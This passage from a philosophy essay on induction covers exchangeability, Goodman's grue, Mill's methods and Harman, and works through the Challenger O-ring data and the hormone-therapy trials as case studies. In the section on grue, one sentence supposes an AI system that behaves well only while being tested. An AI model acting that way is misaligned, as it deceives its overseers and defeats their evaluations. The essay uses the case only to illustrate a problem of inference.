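Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Someone who knew for certain that each lorry independently had a 1% chance of bringing the bridge down could learn nothing about later lorries by watching earlier ones. Under exchangeability, the early cases can be evidence about the later ones. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited sequence to be exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown chance of success θ, with a prior over its possible values. So people who use Laplace's method have to believe that the order of the lorries makes no difference, but they don't have to believe in a hidden chance inside the bridge.

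The judgement that cases are exchangeable rests on something other than the count. Lorry number 10,001, arriving on the first night of severe frost, is exchangeable with the earlier lorries only if frost makes no difference, and the toll-keeper cannot learn from his ledger whether it does.

More mild-weather crossings would not help him, just as more swans on European rivers could not have told anyone about Australia. The philosopher Karl Popper turned this kind of case into an argument against probabilistic accounts of induction. In an example that Martin and colleagues adapt from him, $h_1$ is the hypothesis that all swans are white, and $h_2$ is that they are white in Raleigh, North Carolina, where all the observers are, and black everywhere else. Both guarantee the evidence *x*, that every swan so far has been white, so the evidence raises their probabilities in the same proportion:

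$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid x)}{P(h_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

If two hypotheses both imply that the swans observed will be white, seeing a million white swans leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Popper found this "shattering", though it is less alarming if observers can travel to places where the hypotheses imply different observations.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what the toll-keeper can conclude about frost. Say he is 90% sure that frost makes no difference to the bridge. If it does make a difference, he has no idea how the bridge will behave, so he gives the lorry an even chance. Since the 10,000 mild crossings are just as likely either way, they leave his 90% where it was. His probability that the lorry will get across is

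$$0.9 \times \frac{10{,}001}{10{,}002} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.95.$$

Even if he had made ten million crossings, it would still be 0.95, and only evidence about frost could raise it much further. Mill's advice to extend an unexplained regularity only to adjacent cases is much the same, because exchangeability is easiest to believe for those cases.

The best-known example of a long run of past cases failing to predict the next one comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell takes this to show that we need a more refined view of the uniformity of nature than the expectation that past events will repeat.

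Suppose that the man kills his chickens on their hundredth day. After 99 meals, the rule of succession gives a probability of 100/101 that they will be fed again the next morning. Every chicken on the farm could make the same calculation on its hundredth morning and every one would be wrong, so the error can't be excused by the roughly 1% chance of disaster that the rule allows. The mistake is to treat the hundredth day as exchangeable with the others. The man feeds the chickens to fatten them for slaughter, so each meal brings their death closer, and a chicken that knew this would take a large breakfast as a bad sign.

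De Finetti also described a weaker assumption, *partial exchangeability*, under which someone treats cases as interchangeable only within each kind. A toll-keeper could record crossings in mild weather and crossings in frost in separate columns of his ledger, but he would still need some causal knowledge to choose the columns.

### The Challenger launch

By January 1986, NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. The rule of succession gives a probability of 25/26, or about 96%, that the next crew would also return safely. On 28 January, the shuttle Challenger broke up less than two minutes after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

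The forecast temperature for the Challenger launch was 31 °F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) gives the range for earlier launches as 53 °F to 81 °F. The forecast was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the whole record spanned only 28 degrees.

The night before the launch, people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the call from the introduction to a 1989 statistical analysis of the launch by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The participants had a plot of O-ring damage against temperature. It showed damage on both cold and warm flights, and they concluded that the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect. But the plot included only the seven flights with damage. Whoever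 drew it had left out the others, believing that flights without damage carried no information about the effect of temperature.

*The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists all 23 flights for which there were data. One other launch had no data because its boosters sank at sea. All four flights below 65 °F had O-ring damage, but only three of the 19 warmer flights did.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed these 23 flights with logistic regression. This model assumes that the odds of damage change by a constant factor with each degree of temperature. If *p* is the probability that a given O-ring suffers damage at temperature *t*, then

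$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t,$$

and the analyst chooses the α and β that fit the data best. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. From there they estimated the risk of a catastrophic failure of a booster joint, which came to at least 13% at 31 °F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60 °F would have cut it to about 2%. They also derived a probability distribution to express their uncertainty about the risk at 31 °F, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

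Counting successful flights had given an estimated risk of about 4% from all causes together. Even the upper 95% limit, just under 12% for 24 clean flights, is below the risk Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated for the joints alone. The limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to launches like the first 24, and this launch was colder than all of them.

Better statistics would have helped but would not have settled the question, because the estimate for 31 °F goes well beyond the data. Simonoff fits the same type of model to all 23 flights, and his coefficients imply a probability of damage of about 82% for each O-ring at 31 °F. When he leaves out one unusual warm flight, the figure rises to 96%. In a separate example, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, gives a 95% probability of erosion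 for each joint, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%.

Even that interval depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A second curve could match Simonoff's first one down to 53 °F and be flat below that. It would fit the 23 flights exactly as well, because none of them was colder, but at 31 °F it would give a probability of damage of only 26%. The two curves are related in the same way as the two hypotheses about swans. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, uses Challenger as an example, argues that data cannot settle which model is right outside their range, and would have decision-makers choose according to how pessimistic they are. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz would use the judgement of engineers, which seems better where engineers with relevant knowledge are available.

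Morton Thiokol had a reason besides the count of past flights to expect the curve to keep rising below 53 °F. In its fax to NASA, as Cherry's reprint records, the company recommended the launch and described the temperature data as inconclusive, but it also noted that colder O-rings would be harder and that harder ones would take longer to seat.

O-ring damage would not necessarily destroy a shuttle, because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first. No second O-ring had ever failed, so the record gave almost no indication of how often one would. The committee left this probability for experts to estimate. If the second ring had a 25% chance of failing once erosion reached it, the 90% interval for the probability of a joint failure somewhere on the shuttle ran from 1% to about 12%. The two ends of that interval could support different decisions.

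NASA's managers were far more confident than any of these calculations justifies. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that they put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the rule of three, supporting the managers' figure would take 300,000 flights without a loss. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". In effect, they treated shuttle launches as exchangeable with one another but not with launches of other rockets.

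The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that flights continued after NASA had identified the O-ring problem because it had not yet caused a disaster, according to The Public's Radio in *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. Each safe return added to the count of successes. If NASA had instead counted launches without O-ring damage, it would have had 16 successes in 23, and the rule of succession would have given a probability of only 17/25, or 68%, that the next launch would avoid damage. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about which description of a record one ought to project, but here the engineers had good reason to prefer the count of launches without damage, because the designers had not meant the O-rings to erode at all.

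NASA officials treated even damage to the shuttle's O-rings as evidence of safety. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. He wrote that such a bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing.

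## The post hoc fallacy: mistaking sequence for cause

Someone who counts past cases can be wrong about what will happen next, and even if their predictions are good, they can be wrong about why the cases turned out as they did. People commit the *post hoc fallacy* when they conclude that A caused B only because B came after A. The name is short for the Latin *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

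Mill discusses this fallacy in the same chapter as simple enumeration but treats them as separate errors. Simple enumeration means expecting a pattern to continue. In Mill's view, people who commit the post hoc fallacy are right to look for a cause but settle on one without good evidence. Some of his contemporaries attributed England's industrial lead to its restrictions on trade because the country had prospered under them. Mill objects that "a hundred other antecedents could show an equally strong title". He allows that a single case has some value as confirmation if other evidence already suggests that the supposed cause tends to produce the effect.

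People can make either mistake without the other. A toll-keeper who sends a lorry over a bridge in the first severe frost because every lorry so far has got across may be predicting badly, but he has no opinion about what holds the bridge up. Anyone who blamed the failure of Melbourne's King Street Bridge on the steam crane only because it had crossed seconds earlier would commit the post hoc fallacy without counting or predicting anything. They might be right, since the crane could have lengthened a crack, but they would need more evidence than the order of events.

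### Why B may follow A anyway

Sometimes the sequence is a coincidence. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial in which about 30 of every 10,000 women taking a placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease each year. If a million such women started taking a sugar pill on the same day, at that rate about 58 would have a heart attack or die of coronary heart disease within a week, and many of their families would blame the pill.

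Repetition is a fairly good safeguard against mistaking coincidence for cause. If B happens on one day in ten regardless of A, the chance that it follows A three times out of three is only 1 in 1,000. But someone who considers 1,000 possible causes should expect about one of them to be followed by B all three times by chance.

Repeated observation does not rule out a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. Suppose the toll-keeper lights a brazier on cold nights and finds new cracks in the girders the next morning. The cold makes him light the brazier, and it also makes the steel easier to crack. If he blames the brazier, he will seem to be right after another hundred such nights. He could discover his mistake by leaving the brazier unlit on some cold nights and lighting it on some warm ones.

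People may also record only some of the cases. Bacon tells of a man in a temple who was shown a picture of people who had escaped a shipwreck after making vows to the gods. When he was asked whether he admitted the gods' power, he asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. Bacon thinks that astrology, omens and dream interpretation survive because people notice the events that confirm a belief and pass over the more numerous ones that don't.

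Suppose 1,000 sailors are shipwrecked, half of them make vows, and one in five survives whether or not he made a vow. The 100 survivors who made vows each put up a picture. A visitor who applied Laplace's rule of succession to the pictures would give the next sailor who makes a vow a 101/102 chance of surviving, when the real chance is 1/5. The man in Bacon's story asks about the 400 who made vows and drowned, and counting them would correct the prediction. To learn whether vows help, he would also have to ask about the 500 sailors who made no vow, 100 of whom survived. Whoever left the flights without O-ring damage off the plot before the Challenger launch made a similar mistake.

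The last possibility, *regression to the mean*, is easy to miss because nobody has left anything out. Cases selected for being extreme on one occasion will usually be less extreme on the next. Imagine 200 people who each have a blood pressure of 130 on half of all days and 150 on the other half. A doctor measures them all once and gives a pill to the 100 or so who measure 150. At their next visit, about half of this group will measure 130, so the group's average will fall from 150 to about 140 even if the pill has no effect.

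Real patients differ in their usual blood pressure as well as from day to day, so they fall only part of the way back. If the two sets of readings have the same mean μ and the same spread, and are related in a straight line with correlation *r*, the expected second reading for someone who first read *x* is

$$E(\text{second} \mid \text{first} = x) = \mu + r(x - \mu).$$

If readings average 130 and the correlation between a patient's first and second readings is 0.5, patients whose first reading is 160 will average 145 on the second, a fall of 15 points without any treatment. People tend to see a doctor when they feel worse than usual, so useless remedies often appear to work.

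These errors have different consequences for prediction. A coincidence probably won't recur, and the temple pictures are a poor guide to the fate of the next sailor. But new cracks will still tend to appear after nights when the toll-keeper lights his brazier, and the next group of patients with high readings will still improve after taking chalk. Someone who merely expected those patterns to continue would be right. The false belief about the cause becomes harmful when someone acts on it, for example by giving up the brazier to save the bridge.

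### The barometer

Philosophers often illustrate this difference with a barometer. When its reading drops sharply, a storm often follows. The drop is a good sign of a storm but does not cause it. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and accompanies the weather that brings storms.

Suppose that the pressure drops sharply on one day in ten, that the barometer always registers it, and that storms follow on 80% of those days and on 5% of the others. Anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Now suppose a child pushes the needle down on days chosen at random. The chance of a storm on those days is the same as on any day:

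$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.125.$$

A forecaster who trusted the needle would still say 80%. His record of readings and storms is accurate, and he could have kept relying on it if nobody had touched the instrument. But low pressure no longer explains the low reading, so the reading is no longer evidence of low pressure. Philosophers say the relationship between readings and storms is not *invariant* under this intervention.

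A regularity of this kind can also fail without any tampering. A barometer carried up a mountain reads lower because there is less air above it. At 1,000 metres it normally shows about 900 hectopascals, a pressure that only the most violent hurricanes reach at sea level. A forecaster whose records all came from one coastal town could not learn from them that altitude matters, but someone who knew that a barometer responds to the weight of the air could work out before the climb that the reading would fall.

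If A regularly precedes B without causing it, A can still be good grounds for predicting B while conditions stay the same. But people who want to change B, or to predict it after someone else has changed something, need to know whether A causes B.

### Agreement and difference

In the *method of agreement*, one of several methods Mill proposed for finding causes, an investigator collects cases of a phenomenon that have only one other circumstance in common. The investigator concludes that this circumstance is either the cause or the effect of the phenomenon, since the method ignores the order of events. Ducheyne, in *J.S. Mill's Canons of Induction*, gives the example of two people who eat different lunches, drink the same poisoned wine and die soon afterwards. Because their lunches differed, the investigator can rule out the food as the cause.

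This method can mislead when the cases share something the investigator hasn't noticed. In an old joke, a man gets drunk on whisky and soda, then on gin and soda, then on brandy and soda, and gives up soda. He overlooked the alcohol, which the drinks also had in common. Like Bacon's tables, the method also assumes that each kind of effect has a single cause, so the comparison would be worthless if one of the diners had died of a heart attack.

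Mill thought more highly of his *method of difference*, which compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it doesn't, where the two are alike in every circumstance except one. That circumstance is the cause, an indispensable part of the cause, or the effect. If a lamp lights when someone presses a switch and stays dark otherwise, with nothing else changed, pressing the switch is at least part of the cause. According to Ducheyne, Mill believed that two cases so alike seldom occur in nature, and that investigators generally have to produce them by experiment. Mill became more cautious over successive editions of his book, and came to treat conclusions reached by his methods as open to revision.

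Such a comparison establishes a cause only under the background conditions in which it was made. Ducheyne stresses that if A makes the difference when B and C are present, the investigator has learned that A produces the effect under conditions B and C. For example, pressing a switch lights a lamp when the house has electricity but not during a power cut, and no number of successful presses on ordinary days would have revealed this.

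The post hoc fallacy is often a careless use of the method of difference. A man with a cold takes a pill, feels better three days later, and concludes that the pill cured him, as if nothing else had changed. The same reasoning is fine for a light switch, because little else is likely to change in a fraction of a second. It is poor for a cold, which goes away by itself, and risky for an AI company that retrains a system and then sees it misbehave less.

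No doctor can find two women who are alike in every respect except that one takes a drug. In a *randomised trial*, researchers instead compare large groups and assign women to them at random. Women who smoke, exercise or have weak hearts are then about equally likely to end up in either group, and so are women with risk factors that nobody has thought of. This partly solves the worst problem with Bacon's method, that the true cause may be missing from the list of candidates. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

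The benefit of randomisation is easy to see in symbols. Let *R* be the risk of heart disease in a group, and let $R^0_{\text{users}}$ be the risk that the users of a drug would have had without it. Then

$$R_{\text{users}} - R_{\text{others}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{users}} - R^0_{\text{users}})}_{\text{effect of the drug}} + \underbrace{(R^0_{\text{users}} - R_{\text{others}})}_{\text{difference without the drug}}.$$

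Suppose that, per 10,000 women each year, the drug's users would have had 18 heart attacks without it but have 20 with it, while the other women have 30. The drug is harmful, yet its users have a third fewer heart attacks because their risk was lower to begin with. When chance decides who takes the drug, the two groups have the same underlying risk on average, so the average difference in their heart attack rates is the drug's effect.

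### Hormones and heart disease

In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin. They did so partly on the assumption that it would reduce heart disease as well as treat menopause, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). A lot of evidence supported this assumption. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many observational studies of women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. The risk of heart disease was 30% lower among women taking oestrogen alone and 34% lower among those taking both hormones.

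Doctors also had a causal explanation. Oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and experiments on monkeys had suggested that it protected their arteries. This was a much stronger case than a bare post hoc argument.

The Women's Health Initiative tested this. Rossouw and colleagues report that its researchers recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy, and randomly assigned 8,506 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to an identical-looking placebo. The two groups were very similar at the start, with average ages of 63.2 and 63.3, and 10.5% of each group smoked. Slightly more women in the placebo group had already had a procedure to open or bypass a blocked heart artery (1.5% against 1.1%), but chance will usually produce one or two such differences among about two dozen characteristics.

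The researchers had planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years. After an average of 5.2 years, the board monitoring the trial recommended stopping it, mainly because of extra cases of breast cancer. By then 164 women taking hormones had developed coronary heart disease, compared with 122 taking the placebo, or 37 per 10,000 women a year against 30. The researchers estimated that the hormones had raised the risk by 29%. Strokes rose by 41%, and blood clots in the lungs roughly doubled. Hip fractures fell by a third, and the number of deaths was about the same in both groups.

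The trial is stronger evidence that hormones fail to protect the heart than that they harm it. The simple 95% confidence interval for the relative rate of heart disease ran from 1.02 to 1.63, which only just excludes no effect. Adjusting for the researchers' repeated checks of the results as they came in widens the interval to 0.85 to 1.97, which includes no effect. But even the wider interval excludes the 40% to 50% reduction, or relative rate of 0.5 to 0.6, that the earlier studies had led the researchers to expect.

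At some point, 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets. The researchers still compared everyone in the groups to which they had been randomly assigned, because women who keep taking a tablet may differ from those who stop, and excluding those who stopped could reintroduce confounding. When the researchers instead stopped counting each woman six months after she ceased taking her tablets properly, the estimated increase in heart disease rose from 29% to 51%.

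The cholesterol theory was partly right. Among women whose blood the researchers tested, the hormones lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 12.7% and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 7.3%. But heart disease did not fall, perhaps because the hormones also promote clotting. People who relied on the theory had deduced the result from one known property of the hormones and overlooked everything else at work. Mill describes this error as the counterpart of post hoc reasoning and considers it the special fault of "semi-instructed minds". An engineer makes the same error if he knows only the load at which a girder bends and concludes that frost makes a bridge safer.

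### Why the earlier studies were wrong

The usual explanation is confounding. According to Andrew Gelman's blog (2005), the women who took hormones and those who did not "differed systematically". Users tended to be richer and better educated and to see doctors more often, all of which are associated with healthier hearts. On this account, hormone use resembled the barometer reading. It indicated that a woman was at low risk, but giving hormones to other women would not lower their risk. Hormone use may still indicate low risk. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers observational studies published from 2000 to 2019, in which users had 21% fewer heart attacks.

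Confounding is probably only part of the explanation, because many studies were also missing cases, much as the temple was missing pictures. *Point*, a commentary on how epidemiologists choose whom to follow, explains that studies often enrolled women who were already taking hormones. In randomised trials, the extra heart attacks came mostly in the first years of use. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting, and died or stopped taking the tablets, would never have entered such a study as a current user. In the Women's Health Initiative, 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed heart disease in the first year, compared with 25 and 24 in the fourth. The yearly figures are erratic, though, and Rossouw and colleagues found no statistically significant trend.

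In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) tested this explanation on the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a series of trials and compared women who were just starting hormones with similar women who were not. The apparent protection largely disappeared. Starters had a 42% higher risk over the first two years and a 4% lower risk over the whole period, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. They concluded that the length of follow-up and the time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement with the trial. If they are right, the way people had compared the women was much more misleading than the observational data themselves.

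*Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) makes a similar comparison using the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study. After adjustment for confounding and for time since starting therapy, the observational results were close to the trial's, except for some remaining difference for stroke.

According to the *timing hypothesis*, hormones protect healthy arteries but harm ones that are already diseased, so their effect depends on time since menopause. Most women in the trial were more than ten years past menopause, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy*, whereas women outside trials usually start hormones earlier. In 2007 researchers reanalysed the Women's Health Initiative's two hormone trials, one of which tested oestrogen alone. NEJM Clinician reports that women given hormones had 6 fewer cases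 of heart disease per 10,000 women a year if they were within ten years of menopause, and 17 more if they were at least 20 years past it. The trend was not statistically significant, and it came mainly from the trial of oestrogen alone.

Later evidence is mixed. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (Buzduga, Bobu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial in which women who started early had about half the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure. But the trial was small, and the women knew which treatment they were getting. In a trial designed to test the hypothesis, oestrogen slowed the thickening of artery walls only in women who had recently gone through menopause, but the researchers did not measure heart attacks. In a Swedish study of more than 900,000 women aged 50 to 58, women taking oral oestrogen and progestin had a 21% higher risk of heart disease.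 That study was observational, so confounding could have affected it too. Buzduga and colleagues advise against using hormones to prevent heart disease at any age.

The timing hypothesis is plausible but unproven. If it is true, the 2002 trial's result was correct for the women in it, and doctors who applied it to a healthy 50-year-old were extrapolating to a background that few of its participants shared. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to remove heart disease from the boxed warning on hormone products. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the new labels will recommend starting within ten years of menopause or before age 60. Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, a law firm's summary, notes that none of the studies cited in support of the change was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial.

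## Does enumeration depend on explanation?

Philosophers have questioned whether the toll-keeper's count and the engineer's mechanism are independent grounds for prediction. Some argue that a count of past cases supports a prediction only when backed by an explanation of why those cases turned out as they did. The toll-keeper would then need some of the engineer's kind of knowledge even to predict that an ordinary lorry will cross. Others argue that causal explanations themselves rest on counts of past cases, which would make the engineer's position less secure than it looks.

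### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that a count cannot even settle which prediction it supports. He invented the word *grue*. Choose a future time *t*, such as the end of 2030, and let $E_x$ mean that somebody examines *x* before *t*. Then

$$\text{grue}(x) \iff (E_x \land \text{green}(x)) \lor (\neg E_x \land \text{blue}(x)).$$

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. Simple enumeration therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But an emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is grue only if it is blue, so the two conclusions contradict each other about every such emerald. Examining more emeralds before 2031 will not help, because each green one fits both conclusions. Goodman called a description *projectible* if people can properly extend it from observed cases to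 unobserved ones, and asked what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour. Those that nobody examines by the end of 2030 would have to be blue, and they could already be blue in the ground today.

A natural objection to "grue" is that, unlike "green", it mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. A thing is *bleen* if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a date.

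The toll-keeper faces a realistic version of the riddle. A bridge is "fair-weather sound" if it holds lorries in mild weather and drops them in severe frost. All 10,000 crossings fit this description as well as they fit "sound", and it may have been true of the Duplessis Bridge. So a rule that bans every awkward description will sometimes ban the true one. An AI system that behaves well only when someone is testing it would raise the same problem.

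### Choosing what to project

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have made predictions about green things for thousands of years, and nobody has made any about grue things. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict with each other, he recommended keeping the one whose terms people have used more often in predictions.

Entrenchment describes people's practice fairly well, but it is a weak reason to expect a prediction to come true. European doctors projected the four humours for many centuries without learning much about disease. Entrenchment is also a record of past cases, so someone who wonders whether "green" will still be useful for prediction after 2030 can wonder the same about entrenched terms in general.

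Willard Van Orman Quine, in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, appealed to similarity. Green things resemble one another and form a kind, while grue things do not. He thought people are born with a rough sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it, since animals that grouped foods and predators badly tended to die before breeding. This may explain why nobody is inclined to generalize with "grue". It gives less reason to trust predictions about how steel will behave at −30 °C, because our ancestors never needed to make them, though Quine expected science to improve on the innate groupings.

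Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that we can use natural kinds to identify which generalisations are justified. A perfect cube is about as natural a shape as there is, yet no chemist would conclude from one cubic crystal of table salt that all salt crystals are cubes. Salt that crystallises in the presence of urea can form octahedra. Norton also points out that philosophers often define natural kinds as those that support induction. On that definition, the advice to generalise only about natural kinds just means that we should generalise where generalising works.

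Richard Boyd's account avoids this circle. He defines a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a bird species, for example, resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed. On this view, whether a property can be projected depends on causal structure.

Causal knowledge gives us a reason to expect future emeralds to be green rather than blue. Traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal make emeralds green. For them all to be grue, something would have to link a stone's colour to the date on which somebody first looks at it. We can imagine such a link, for instance if the blue stones lay only in deep seams that miners will not reach until after 2030, and a geologist could investigate whether such seams exist. Causal knowledge also shows why "fair-weather sound" deserves more attention than "grue",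 since frost affects how steel breaks and the date does not.

But people learned what chromium does by studying a limited number of stones, and they could have described the results in grue-like terms. We must therefore already know which descriptions of chromium to project before we can use causal knowledge to decide which descriptions of emeralds to project.

### Harman's argument

Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, argued in 1965 that enumeration always depends on explanation when it is any good. His paper, which also appeared in Spanish as *Inferencia a la mejor explicación* (Harman, 2016), gave the name *inference to the best explanation* to accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. A detective who decides that the butler did it reasons this way, and so does a physicist who infers from experimental data that there are subatomic particles.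 Harman could not see how to describe the physicist's inference as enumeration. He then argued that we don't need enumeration as a separate form of inference at all:

1. The fact that all observed As have been B sometimes warrants the conclusion that all As are B, and sometimes does not. The difference lies in what else we know, and we always know something else.
2. Other hypotheses could account for the same observations. For example, somebody may have rigged the sample to mislead us.
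3. We are warranted in concluding that all As are B when this hypothesis is better than its rivals in the light of all the evidence, for instance because it is simpler or more plausible.
4. Accepting a hypothesis on such grounds is inference to the best explanation.

So every warranted enumeration is an inference to the best explanation. Harman treats predictions about the next case in the same way. We have to compare the hypothesis that the next A will be like the earlier ones with the hypothesis that it will be different, and the prediction is unwarranted if we have no reason to rule out a change. A toll-keeper who knows nothing about frost has no such reason, so Harman is right that his prediction is unwarranted.

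*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* stresses the word "warranted". Harman's claim is about what it takes to justify a conclusion, and it allows that people often reach one without considering any rivals. For example, researchers who watch a rat find its way through a maze may have already ruled out a scent trail by cleaning the maze between trials. They may also think of scent only when a colleague mentions it, and have to run another experiment.

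The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and a small calculation shows how little a count can do in its place. Suppose someone shows you a series of balls from a large urn, and all of them are red. Perhaps every ball in the urn is red, perhaps only half are red and the draws came out red by luck, or perhaps half are red and the person is showing you only those. Say you start by giving these explanations probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.

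| Explanation | Before any draws | After 10 red balls | After 100 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the balls are red | 45% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Half are red, and the draws were lucky | 45% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Half are red, and someone is choosing them | 10% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

After ten red balls, the run is very unlikely to be luck, but another 90 do not make cheating any less likely, because a cheat would show you red balls every time. To reduce that possibility, you would have to draw the balls yourself or learn something about the person showing them. Harman is therefore right that the count alone does not warrant the conclusion, because you need other knowledge to judge whether the sample is biased.

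It is less clear that this other knowledge has to be about explanation. The calculation uses only probabilities, and it counts against luck because ten red balls in a row would be very unlikely by luck. Norton makes a similar criticism of inference to the best explanation in science. In real examples, he finds that the preferred hypothesis needs no special explanatory power, because its rival either conflicts with the evidence or requires extra, unsupported assumptions.

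Harman also says little about what makes one explanation better than another, beyond listing simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and whether it is ad hoc. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses Bas van Fraassen's objection that the chosen explanation may be merely "the best of a bad lot", which is the same as Bacon's problem of the missing candidate.

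Harman's second argument is about knowledge. Suppose a table in an engineering handbook gives the correct strength of a steel, but only because a printer's error turned a wrong figure into the right one. A reader who relies on the table has a true belief and good reason for it, yet most people would deny that she *knows* the figure. Harman's explanation is that she first inferred, wrongly, that the figure is there because an expert believed it. If she were merely extending a past correlation between printed figures and true ones, it would be hard to see why the misprint mattered. This is a good point about knowledge, but it does less to show how confident she should be about the next table.

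### Do generalisations explain anything?

In 1968 Robert Ennis attacked the idea that "all ravens are black" explains why the observed ravens were black. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, agrees with him. Someone who asks why a particular raven is black learns very little from being told that all ravens are.

Harman replied in the same year that a law does explain an observed correlation. He also stated his thesis carefully: whenever enumeration warrants a conclusion, people can reach the same conclusion by inference to the best explanation. Weintraub finds the reply unsatisfying because Harman counts every merit of a hypothesis, including simplicity and plausibility, as part of how well it explains. "The best explanation" then means little more than "the best hypothesis", which nobody would deny we should infer. A real explanation of the ravens' colour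 might mention their genes, but people were confident that ravens are black long before anyone knew about genes.

Her own, more interesting defence of Harman's conclusion starts from an observation by the philosopher H. H. Price that experience is full of gaps. Most people have seen many flames without feeling any heat from them. On a strict count, these cases of flame without heat refute the rule that flames are hot. Nobody treats them that way, because we can explain that the heat spread out and we were too far away to feel it.

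Other gaps cannot be explained this way. Someone who sometimes eats cheese without getting a migraine has to give up the rule that cheese always causes them one, since they could hardly have had a migraine without feeling it. But if fog hides the far end of the bridge on 40 nights, the fog explains why the toll-keeper can't see it, so those nights are not evidence that the bridge collapsed. We therefore use explanation to decide whether a case is an exception or an incomplete observation.

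Weintraub extends this to records without gaps. She suggests that "all ravens are black" explains why an observer has met only black ravens, even if it doesn't explain the colour of any particular raven. She admits that a rival hypothesis would explain this equally well, namely that there are many ravens of other colours but only the black ones visit places where people go. We reject this rival because it is less probable. Europeans could have given the same reason for rejecting the true hypothesis that all black swans lived in places no European had been.

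This argument shows that even a simple record of past cases depends on explanation, because someone has to decide what to record. However, it doesn't show that a good explanation of those cases will hold under new conditions.

There may be a deeper connection in the probabilities themselves. Laplace treated every value of the chance of success as equally likely. He could have treated every *sequence* of outcomes as equally likely, which sounds just as impartial. But then, after 10,000 safe crossings, the sequence in which the next lorry crosses and the sequence in which it falls would still be equally probable:

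$$P(\text{next succeeds} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Someone who started this way could not learn from experience. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* proposes using explanatory priority to choose between such interpretations of impartiality. On this approach, one could argue that a bridge's chance of holding helps explain the sequence of crossings, but not the reverse, so we should be impartial about the chance. If this is right, Laplace's rule already depends on an assumption about what explains what. A follower of de Finetti, who doesn't believe in hidden chances, could still reach Laplace's figure, but would need another reason for choosing the prior that produces it.

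### Reducing explanation to enumeration

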